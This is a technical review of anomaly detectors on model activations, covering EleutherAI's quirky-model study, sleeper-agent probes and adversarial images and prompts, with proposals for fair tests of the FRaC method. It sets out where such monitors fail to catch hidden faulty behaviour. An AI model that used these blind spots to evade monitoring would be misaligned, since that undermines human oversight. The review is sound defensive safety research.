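Johnston and colleagues ran the experiment on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used several detectors, but none was FRaC or another per-feature regression method. The table gives the mean AUROC for detectors that learned only from trusted data.

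| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LOF on activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Count of SAE features never active in trusted data | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis distance on SAE features, ignoring correlations | Not reported | 0.729 |
| Mahalanobis distance after a normalizing flow | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Probability assigned by the flow itself | Not reported | 0.581 |

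The SAE and flow variants did no better than simpler detectors run on raw activations. The order of the top two, LOF and Mahalanobis distance, is uncertain because an earlier report by EleutherAI, which also ran this study, gave Mahalanobis distance an average AUROC of 0.871 on Mistral, which would put it ahead of LOF. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 can catch few anomalies at a practical false positive rate.

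The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for LOF, with the scores combined across layers.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | Not reported | 0.915 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.846 | 0.583 |
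| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (NLI) | 0.513 | 0.558 |

On Llama, LOF averages about 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks and 0.56 on the others. Three of the five low scores come from tasks where Llama never learned the intended difference in behaviour (hemisphere, SciQ and NLI), so there was little to detect. Without these three, Llama's averages would be 0.84 for LOF and 0.86 for Mahalanobis distance, although five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

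The population and sentiment results are more worrying, because Llama did learn the faulty rules there and detection was still close to chance. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect. It then gave further work on the methods a lower priority.

### Names, answers and distribution shift

An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version. With more names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did better only on modular addition, and it did much worse on some other tasks.

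The new design removes the simplest shortcut, because no name in the test set appears in the trusted set. But fine-tuning still encourages the model to represent whether a name is Bob-like, and a detector could respond to that representation even if the model's answers barely change. This may have happened with modular addition on Mistral. Johnston and colleagues report that the model failed to learn quirky behaviour on this task, yet LOF reached 0.999.

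Detection didn't depend on the two rules giving different answers. For LOF on Mistral, the mean AUROC was 0.841 on questions where the rules agreed and 0.807 where they disagreed. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect an unusual cause behind an ordinary answer. However, a detector that responded only to Bob-like names would also work when the answers agreed. A clearer test would keep the name and change only whether the model uses the faulty rule, or keep the rule and change the cue that triggers it.

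In two data sets, the correct answers also differed sharply between easy and hard examples. In SciQ, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. In the population data, every easy Alice-like example was "true" and every hard one was "false". A detector trained on the easy examples could therefore flag a normal test prompt just because its answer was false.

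Detection sometimes worked despite the shift. With Mistral, LOF scored 0.987 on the population task but only 0.619 on SciQ. With Llama, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.365 on SciQ, so it tended to rank the Alice-like prompts as more anomalous than the Bob-like ones.

In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations on the population task, the direction of greatest variation in layer 16 separates Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the second direction separates easy from hard questions. Difficulty in this task depends on a city's population, so the second direction may represent city size. Without labels to single out the first direction, a detector can succeed only if the Bob-like prompts are further from the trusted data, by its own measure of distance, than the hard questions are.

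### Linear separability

Johnston and colleagues found that detection worked best where the activations for the two kinds of prompt had clearly different averages. For each layer, they measured

separation = squared distance between the two averages / total variance of all the test activations

No detector in this comparison did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the notable exception, perhaps because of its shift in answers. EleutherAI found that Llama had less separation than Mistral, which helps explain Llama's poorer results. An operator can't use the separation to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous.

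Activations can become unusual without their averages changing. In the earlier two-feature example, reversing the correlation from 0.9 to −0.9 leaves both averages at zero, so the separation is also zero, but feature regression would still have an AUROC of about 0.85. The quirky tasks therefore mostly measure how well methods detect a shift of the whole group, and feature regression has no special advantage on that kind of anomaly.

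The SAE results are consistent with this. Mahalanobis distance on SAE features ignored all correlations between features, but it scored 0.729, about the same as the detectors that used correlations among raw activations. In these tasks, most of the signal that the detectors could find seems to come from unusual values of individual features.

### Would feature regression give similar results?

Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail together. Across data sets and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and LOF had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance and the count of new SAE features was 0.99. Since FRaC would use the same activations, it might well succeed on the same tasks.

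These detectors weight the activations quite differently, which strengthens the argument. LOF finds neighbours using plain distances, which treat all directions alike, while Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions in which normal data varies little. If such a large change in weighting hardly affects which tasks are easy, the exact weighting may not matter much.

But linear feature regression favours low-variance directions more strongly than either of the other two. Suppose there are 100 independent directions, and normal activations have 100 times as much variance in half of them as in the other half. An anomaly moves the activations in a single direction, far enough to add 50 to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

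| Direction of the shift | Rise in squared Mahalanobis distance | Rise in feature-regression sum |
|---|---|---|
| Low normal variance | 3.5 standard deviations | 5.0 standard deviations |
| High normal variance | 3.5 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |

Feature regression would do better than Mahalanobis distance if quirky behaviour moved the activations in directions where trusted prompts hardly vary, and would miss it if trusted prompts varied a lot in those directions. This assumes Gaussian activations and features that are about equally predictable. We can't tell from the population plots which is the case, because they include the Bob-like prompts, which may themselves produce much of the variation in the main direction. A larger ridge penalty would bring the weighting closer to plain distance and back into the range that has been tried.

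The correlations also compare performance on whole tasks, so they don't show whether two detectors flag the same inputs. The gap between arithmetic and other tasks could produce a high correlation almost by itself. If two detectors both had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the same half of the tasks and 0.50 on the rest, with unrelated variations of about 0.05 around those averages, their AUROCs would still have a correlation of 0.95.

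The agreement was much weaker with detectors that use *attribution*. Attribution estimates how much the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attributions was 0.60.

Attribution-based detectors were worse overall, but they sometimes worked where activation-based detectors failed. On Mistral's NLI task, LOF scored 0.957 with attributions and 0.513 with activations. FRaC could also use attributions as its features. Both models have 32 attention heads per layer, so a table with one effect per head would need only 32 predictors per layer instead of 4,096. Combining the two kinds of evidence might not help, since Johnston and colleagues found that simple combinations of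 activation- and attribution-based detectors did not improve performance.

### Scoring a whole batch

Scoring a batch of inputs together worked better than scoring each one separately. EleutherAI's best average on Mistral was 0.94 with a batch method and 0.87 when scoring inputs separately. Johnston and colleagues report a smaller gain on Llama, from 0.762 with LOF to 0.791 with the same batch method.

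The method, called *quantum entropy*, first rescales the activations so that trusted data have the same variance in every direction. It then looks for directions in which the untrusted batch varies much more than the trusted data. An input's score lies between its Mahalanobis distance and its distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

A batch of inputs can reveal an anomalous direction that a single input would not. Suppose the rescaled trusted data have variance 1 in each of 1,000 independent directions, and half of the batch is shifted by 5 along one of them. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds an average of 25, so the AUROC is about 0.65. But the batch's variance along the affected direction is 7.25 instead of 1. If the batch is large enough to identify that direction, scoring inputs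 on it alone raises the AUROC above 0.99.

This advantage depends on the anomalies being common and similar to one another. If one input in 10,000 were anomalous, the variance in the example would rise to just 1.0025, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error. Anomalies were not rare in Johnston and colleagues' tests, and every Bob-like prompt in a task triggered the same faulty rule. If an attacker used a new method each time, the resulting anomalies would not share a common direction.

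A shift in ordinary traffic can also create excess variance. If the direction for city size had dominated the population batch, the detector would have separated easy questions from hard ones. Batch scoring did poorly on some tasks, scoring 0.538 on Llama's population task after combining layers. But on Mistral's sentiment task it scored 0.975, while LOF scored 0.658.

Johnston and colleagues say that the batch detectors learned from trusted data and unlabelled test data. EleutherAI's second update instead describes the extra data as easy quirky examples. Either way, the detectors had access to anomalous inputs, so the comparison reflects the value of both that access and batch scoring.

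An engineer could adapt FRaC by fitting one copy to trusted activations and another to the untrusted batch, then subtracting the second score from the first. An input would score highly if the relationships among its features were unusual in the trusted data but common in the batch. Johnston and colleagues tested a similar comparison using two Gaussian models. It averaged 0.828 on Mistral, well below quantum entropy and slightly below ordinary LOF, so using the batch does not necessarily help.

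### Out-of-distribution images and text

Image models provide more evidence that a detector can use activations to find unusual inputs without being trained on any. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) fitted a Gaussian to the features that pretrained image classifiers computed for photographs of normal products. Mahalanobis distance under this Gaussian detected manufacturing defects with an average AUROC of 0.958 across 15 product categories. The conditions were favourable because each detector covered a single kind of product, whereas a language model's ordinary inputs are much more varied.

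Other image detectors resemble feature regression more closely than Mahalanobis distance does. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes methods that keep the principal components with the most normal variance and measure the part of an activation vector that those components fail to reconstruct. This part should be small for normal inputs. These methods ignore deviations along the kept components and count the rest, while linear feature regression makes the same distinction gradually.

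*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) suggests that the leftover directions may carry a useful signal. Training an image classifier pushes the features of images in the same class towards the same point, so most of the variation between features lies in a few main directions. The paper reports that out-of-distribution images overlap heavily with normal ones in the original features but separate once its method amplifies the leftover part. Its detector still combines the main and leftover parts, with an adjustable weight.

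In a simulation of failing camera sensors, the paper attributes the detector's sensitivity to noise in the leftover directions. That sensitivity is helpful for monitoring a camera but could be a nuisance for monitoring a model's behaviour. For example, a new hospital scanner might add slight noise to every image without changing any diagnosis, and a detector that emphasises low-variance directions would be especially likely to flag those images.

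The part of the features that a reconstruction misses may not affect the model's output. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes its main directions from the weights of the classifier's last layer, so it needs no training data. It scores each input by its reconstruction error. With ten classes and 512 features, the last layer can respond to at most ten independent directions. If the method keeps all of them, the error measures only changes that cannot affect the class scores. The method can therefore correctly flag an unusual image even when the unusual part does not affect those scores.

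*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) also uses relationships between activations. It compares pairwise correlations within an image with those in the training data. The paper reported the best results of its time without using any out-of-distribution examples. Earlier layers were much more informative than later ones. These results support the basic idea behind feature regression, but FRaC learns how features vary together across inputs, whereas a Gram matrix summarises which features occur together within one image.

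*RangeAD* (2026) records the normal range of each neuron in a classifier and counts how many neurons fall outside their ranges on a new input, without modelling relationships between neurons. This takes little extra computation because the network computes the activations anyway. In the two-feature example, ranges from −2.3 to 2.3 would flag both values of (4, 4) and neither value of (1, −1), the opposite of what linear feature regression does. The range count would therefore combine well with FRaC, and it is also a baseline that FRaC should have to outperform.

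*TAD-Bench* (2025) ran standard detectors on text embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a passage. A detector that did very well on one data set could do poorly on another.

These differences are also somewhat predictable. *Text-ADBench* (2025) compared detectors on 33 embeddings of each text collection and found that past results could effectively predict how a new detector would perform, or how detectors would perform on a new collection. Someone testing FRaC could start with a few collections on which existing detectors differ, then check whether its results on the others follow the predicted pattern. If they did, feature regression would probably be adding little new. A higher score on a collection where the usual detectors fail would be more interesting.

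### Detectors that have learned from anomalies

Detectors trained with more information often have higher AUROCs. The AUROCs below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the second column shows the information each detector was given in advance.

| Detector | Training examples | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (Rippel and colleagues) | Normal images | Manufacturing defects | 0.958 |
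| LOF (Johnston and colleagues) | Trusted prompts | Quirky Mistral and Llama | 0.846 and 0.762 |
| Misconception probe (Johnston and colleagues) | Labelled misconceptions and correct statements | Quirky Mistral | 0.642 |

Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of four kinds of problem image: corrupted, out-of-distribution, adversarial and simply misclassified. Its inputs were the last hidden layer's activations and the network's sorted output probabilities. Its AUROC was between 0.941 and 0.973 on three sets of images. This shows that the activations contained enough information to separate the problem images from correctly classified ones, though a detector trained only on normal images might not find the same boundary.

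Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) falls between the two approaches. Anthropic built *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, from generic pairs of questions and answers. Used on models that misbehave when a trigger appears, the probes achieved an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic also found that the trigger's effect was very prominent in these models' activations, in some cases as the direction of greatest variation among coding questions with and without the trigger.

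Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe based on common misconceptions, but it averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. The probe wasn't trained on the faulty rules, and the model may represent errors produced by those rules differently from common misconceptions. Unlike FRaC, this kind of probe requires a good guess about what the anomaly will resemble.

Labels also affect which features are useful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes using SAE features outperformed probes on raw activations when computing time was limited. In the quirky study, SAE features gave no such gain in detectors trained only on trusted data, possibly because a classifier with labels can pick out the few relevant SAE features, while an anomaly detector has to allow for unusual values in all of them.

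Operators may eventually have a few labels, because reviewers will confirm that some alarms are real. *TripletAD* (2026) presents a detector that learns from a small number of labelled anomalies in embeddings. It reports that anomalies make up at least 5% of most public embedding benchmarks, so it also tests with the share reduced to 2% and 1%. It also lists the best AUROC that any single feature achieves on each data set, which would help show where a high score for feature regression proves little.

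## Tests on adversarial inputs

Nobody appears to have published a test of FRaC, or of any other detector that predicts each activation from the rest, on adversarial inputs. The closest work predicts whole layers of an image classifier from its last layer. Most of the related evidence also comes from adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with small pixel changes that a person may not notice but that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

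### Why an attack may or may not break relationships

A typical attack adjusts the pixels until the classifier's output changes, without trying to preserve the usual relationships between hidden activations. In photographs of cats, activations that respond to fur, whiskers and pointed ears tend to rise together. An attack that changes the output to "truck" might change a few of these activations a lot and leave the others nearly unchanged, a combination that real photographs rarely produce.

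But an attack can also preserve the relationships between features. Suppose an input has the values (1, 1) for the earlier pair of features with correlation 0.9. If the classifier's answer depends only on the first feature, the smallest change that lowers it to −0.5 leaves the second at 1. The feature-regression sum is then about 21, compared with a normal average of 2. If the answer depends equally on both features, the smallest change lowers them together, for example to (−0.5, −0.5). The sum is then only 0.03, because the two values still fit the correlation. The method misses extreme samples for the same reason when their features keep their usual relationships.

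Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a condition under which prediction errors must rise. Let *z* be an image's activations at some layer and *R* the prediction of those activations from the last layer. Let *z*′ and *R*′ be the same quantities after an attack. If the prediction error on normal images is never more than ε, the attack is certain to increase the error when:

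‖*z*′ − *z*‖ > 2ε + ‖*R*′ − *R*‖

The layer has to move further than its prediction does, by more than twice the largest normal error, ε. Suppose ε is 1 and an attack moves the layer by 5. If the prediction moves by 2, the new error is at least 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, which is larger than any normal error. If the prediction also moves by 5, the error may not change at all. That could happen if an attack gave an image of a cat the same activations as a real image of a truck at both layers.

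### What attacks do to activations

In ordinary classifiers, most attacks seem to produce activations that normal images don't. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) plotted activations from clean and attacked images at four depths of an image classifier. The two groups already differed after the first block of layers and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained classifier, which learns from both clean and attacked images, the activations matched closely. They conclude that attacks on ordinary networks create new patterns of activation, while attacks that still work after adversarial training produce patterns like those of normal images.

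They inferred this from plots and did not run a detector. The plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two with t-SNE, which preserves neighbours but not distances, so a wide gap in a plot does not guarantee that a distance-based detector will find one.

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of attacks more directly, using twelve combinations of data set and classifier. They compared each image with an altered copy and tracked how the difference between them grew from layer to layer. The difference grew unusually fast at some layer in about 88% of cases when the alteration was an attack, compared with about 4% when it was a harmless change such as cropping, flipping or random noise. On average, a single step between layers accounted for 70% of the total growth in attacked images. A detector could not use this measurement because it does not have the clean original to compare against.

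The other 12% of attacks stayed within the normal range at every layer. Some were Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for a very small change that still fools the classifier. *DLA* (2019), a paper on an older detector, shows a similar pattern in plots of a small digit classifier's activations, where Carlini–Wagner images overlapped with normal ones more than images from other attacks did.

Adversarial inputs may be easier to detect in later layers. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* reports that adversarial images stood out most in the deepest layers. *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (2022), which concerns text classifiers, cites earlier studies in which the activations of adversarial and normal inputs differed more in deeper layers. The Gram-matrix results on out-of-distribution images showed the reverse, which is another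 reason to use both early and late layers.

### Predicting earlier layers from the last one

Yun and colleagues built a detector that learns only from normal images. For each of the later hidden layers, a small neural network predicts the layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. The detector adds up the squared errors within each layer and computes:

score = (ln *n* − *H*) × ln(average error)

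Here *n* is the number of predicted layers, and *H* is an entropy that is lowest when one layer accounts for most of the error. The first factor is therefore larger when a few layers account for most of the error.

This is feature regression in a broad sense, but unlike FRaC, it never predicts an activation from others in the same layer, so it can miss inconsistencies within a layer that the last layer's activations would not reveal. It also lacks FRaC's error model for each activation, so a few noisy activations can dominate the total.

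Yun and colleagues pair this score with a second one, which measures how much a slight transformation of the image changes the classifier's output, relative to how much it changes the classifier's hidden activations. The table gives the AUROC of each score on two classifiers, ResNet-110 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 for the larger ones of ImageNet. The attacks targeted only the classifier. FGSM changes the image in one step and PGD in many small ones. AutoAttack combines several methods, and Square Attack tries random changes using only the classifier's outputs.

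| Attack | CIFAR-10, prediction errors | CIFAR-10, output stability | ImageNet, prediction errors | ImageNet, output stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| AutoAttack | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Square Attack | 0.85 | 0.97 | Not reported | Not reported |

The results for prediction errors are the best evidence so far that a close relative of FRaC can detect adversarial images. Most of the signal came from the size of the errors, which FRaC also uses. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC across the five attacks was 0.964 for the full score, 0.954 for error size alone and 0.864 for error concentration alone.

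Simpler predictors did slightly better on average. Reducing their depth from five layers to two raised the AUROC on Square Attack by 11 percentage points and lowered it on PGD by 2. This fits the earlier concern that predictors with enough capacity can reproduce the network's own computation. But an engineer who chooses the depth that does best against known attacks is using attack data, even if the predictors never train on it.

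The detector converts each of its two scores to a position on a standard bell curve, based on the score's rank among normal images, and adds the squares. Squaring makes unusually small prediction errors count as suspicious, as well as large ones. FRaC treats inputs with such small errors as especially normal, so someone adapting it to adversarial inputs could easily try this change.

Some results use a fixed threshold, which makes them easier to relate to practical use. A black-box attack limited to 1,000 queries reduced the classifier's accuracy to 5.5% on images it had originally classified correctly. With the detector added and its false positive rate set to 5%, 97.6% of these images were either classified correctly or flagged. This implies that the detector caught about 97.5% of the attacks that fooled the classifier. But a 5% false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than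 most teams could review.

The false positive rate also depends on where the normal images come from. A threshold set for 5% on 5,000 normal images gave 5.6% on another 5,000 from the same source, a difference that chance could easily produce. The same threshold could flag too many normal images when they differed severely from those used to set it. Resetting the threshold with normal images from the new source brought the rate back to 4.5–5.4% in five tests. If this raises the threshold, the detector will catch fewer attacks, so the detection rate has to be measured again.

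### Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

EleutherAI ran an exploratory experiment that tested the detectors from its quirky-model study on adversarial images. Mahalanobis distance on hidden activations had an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance in Carmon2019Unlabeled, an adversarially trained classifier. The accuracy of attribution-based detectors varied greatly between layers in the ordinary classifier and was only marginally better than chance in the adversarially trained one.

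EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* describes adversarial images as relatively easy to detect with off-the-shelf techniques, which seems too optimistic for practical use. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 catches only about 13% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. EleutherAI also did not test whether the detectors themselves could withstand an attack.

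The detector's failure on the adversarially trained classifier fits Siddiqui and Breuel's explanation that the remaining attacks produce activations resembling normal ones. The detector may also have failed because adversarial training makes many attacks fail, and a failed attack may barely change the activations, leaving little to detect. Scoring only the attacks that changed the classifier's answer would distinguish between these explanations.

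An adversarially trained classifier can be the better choice even when detection is poor. The table compares two hypothetical systems, each with a 1% false positive rate. The detection rates correspond to AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.5, and the shares of attacks that fool each classifier are assumptions.

| System | Attacks that fool the classifier | Share of those that the detector catches | Attacks that get through |
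|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95% | 13% | 83% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 40% | 1% | 40% |

The second system lets through fewer than half as many attacks as the first, although its detector is useless. An operator choosing between them should compare the figures in the last column and each classifier's accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training can reduce.

### Earlier detectors for adversarial images

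*Measuring the Contribution of Multiple Model Representations in Detecting Adversarial Instances* (2021) describes neural network invariant checking, a 2019 method by Ma and colleagues that learns regularities from the activations of normal inputs and flags any input that conflicts with them.

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, test consistency without predicting any activation. Their detector works in four steps:

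1. Average the activations of clean images in each class to get one typical point, or prototype, per class.
2. Project the new image's activations and all the prototypes into a random space with far fewer dimensions, and record which prototype is nearest.
3. Repeat this with other random projections.
4. Flag the image if too few projections agree on the most common class.

Feature regression with eight projections from 512 dimensions to 16 achieved an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.98 on untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. The tests covered three classifiers on each of two data sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. Two other detectors scored between 0.30 and 0.79.

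The size of that gap depends heavily on how Drenkow and colleagues set up the two competing detectors. Both are normally trained on attacked images, so the researchers replaced their final step with a one-class support vector machine trained on clean images. They also gave every detector only about 400 clean images. A covariance matrix estimated from 400 samples of 512 activations has no inverse, which may be why the Mahalanobis detector scored between 0.50 and 0.60. With ten times as many clean images from CIFAR-10, it scored between 0.83 and 0.90, while the new method's results changed little. FRaC would also have too few samples, so a comparison on 400 images would reflect its penalties on large weights more than the value of relationships between features.

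Performance was also weaker on harder tests. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for the five deliberate attacks. On CIFAR-10, when the attacks had to produce a chosen wrong class, the AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.89 for three attack methods but only about 0.52 for FGSM.

Random subspaces measure something narrower than feature regression does. Projecting to 16 dimensions typically changes a squared distance by about a third, so the projections disagree mainly when an input is almost equally close to two prototypes. The score therefore reflects how much closer the input is to one class's prototype than to any other, and the projections may also disagree on clean images that are hard to classify. The tests left out clean images that the classifier got wrong, which probably include many of these, so the false positive rate in use could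 be higher. With eight projections, the score can also take at most eight values, so an operator who needs a false positive rate of 0.02% may find no threshold that gives a rate close to it.

In *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (2021), Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues trained a detector on known attacks. They standardised the activations at one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier using clean images, then summarised each image with 176 statistics, such as how many values were unusually low or high. A second neural network learned to recognise clean images and eleven attacks from these statistics. It correctly identified 96% of attacked images, with a false positive rate of 7%.

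One of the 176 statistics, the sum of the absolute standardised activations, separated clean images well from those produced by any of the attacks. It requires no examples of attacks and ignores all relationships between activations. A high AUROC for FRaC on these images would therefore be weak evidence that it detects attacks through those relationships, as with the network attacks that single features could separate.

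A detector trained on known attacks may also do much worse on new ones. In Yun and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, a nearest-neighbour detector trained on attacked images had an AUROC of 0.98 against PGD, but only 0.53 when PGD was left out of its training. Detectors such as FRaC avoid this problem because they train only on normal data, although their accuracy still differs between attacks.

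### Adversarial prompts

Results on images do not carry over directly to adversarial prompts for language models. An image attack makes many tiny changes to a picture without changing its meaning, while a prompt attack changes the words. Some prompt attacks add strings of gibberish, and others wrap a forbidden request in a story or a role, which can be written entirely in fluent, ordinary sentences. The quirky-model study did not test such attacks, because its models misbehaved as a result of fine-tuning rather than crafted prompts.

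*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* points out that anomaly detectors make no assumption about the cause of an anomaly, whereas backdoor detectors usually assume a rare word or pattern in the input. False alarms on prompts are likely to include code, spelling mistakes and uncommon languages.

A test on prompts also has to separate the attack from the topic. If every attacked prompt asks for something harmful and every normal prompt is harmless, a detector can score well by recognising harmful topics. A better test would use four groups:

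| | Plain wording | Attack-style wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Should pass | Should usually pass |
| Harmful request | The model should refuse | The detector should raise an alarm |

The tests should include harmless role-play prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story told by a pirate. If the detector flags these as often as real attacks, it has learned to recognise role-play. Comparing attacks with plain requests for the same harmful content shows whether the detector responds to the attack or to the topic. Results should also separate attacks that worked from those the model refused.

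The false positive rate should be measured on a large and varied sample of ordinary prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 prompts without a false alarm, by the same calculation used earlier for reviewed inputs.

### What a fair test must report

Detectors have often lost accuracy against attackers who took them into account, so researchers have to state what the attackers in their tests knew about the detector. Results against attackers who targeted only the model can help compare detectors but should not be presented as evidence of security.

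The report should name the model and say whether it had adversarial training, because EleutherAI's results were useful for one kind of classifier and worthless for the other. It should also name each attack and the largest change allowed. In most of Yun and colleagues' tests, prediction errors became easier to detect as that limit rose, so testing only large changes would make the detector look better than it is. Averaging the results over attacks can hide a weakness like the one against Square Attack.

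A test should report the detection rate together with a false positive rate that the operator could tolerate, measured on normal inputs, including some that the model gets wrong. It should also include noisy or otherwise damaged inputs. If a detector flags random noise as readily as an attack of the same size, its alarms are weak evidence of an attack.

Yun and colleagues report that their detector and an adversarially trained classifier together handled about 93% of attacked images in one test, at a 5% false positive rate. This figure includes both the images that the classifier still got right and those that the detector flagged, so it doesn't show how much the detector adds. That would require the share of attacked images that the classifier gets right on its own and the share of successful attacks that the detector catches.

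Like other related samples, a clean photograph and its attacked copy must stay on the same side of the split between training and testing. The clean test images should also be new to the classifier. Manohar-Alers and colleagues used all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images as clean examples, including the 50,000 in the standard training set. A classifier's activations can differ on images it was trained on, which could make clean images easier to tell apart from attacked ones than they would be in use.

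The most useful test of FRaC would compare its normalized surprisal with Mahalanobis distance and the sum of absolute standardised values, using the same activations and clean training images for all three. If the sum does as well as the others, the attacks can be detected from individual activations, and there is no need to train thousands of predictors. If Mahalanobis distance does better than the sum but FRaC adds nothing, correlations between activations matter, but Mahalanobis distance is enough. FRaC would justify its extra computation only if it caught attacks that both other scores missed at the same false positive rate.
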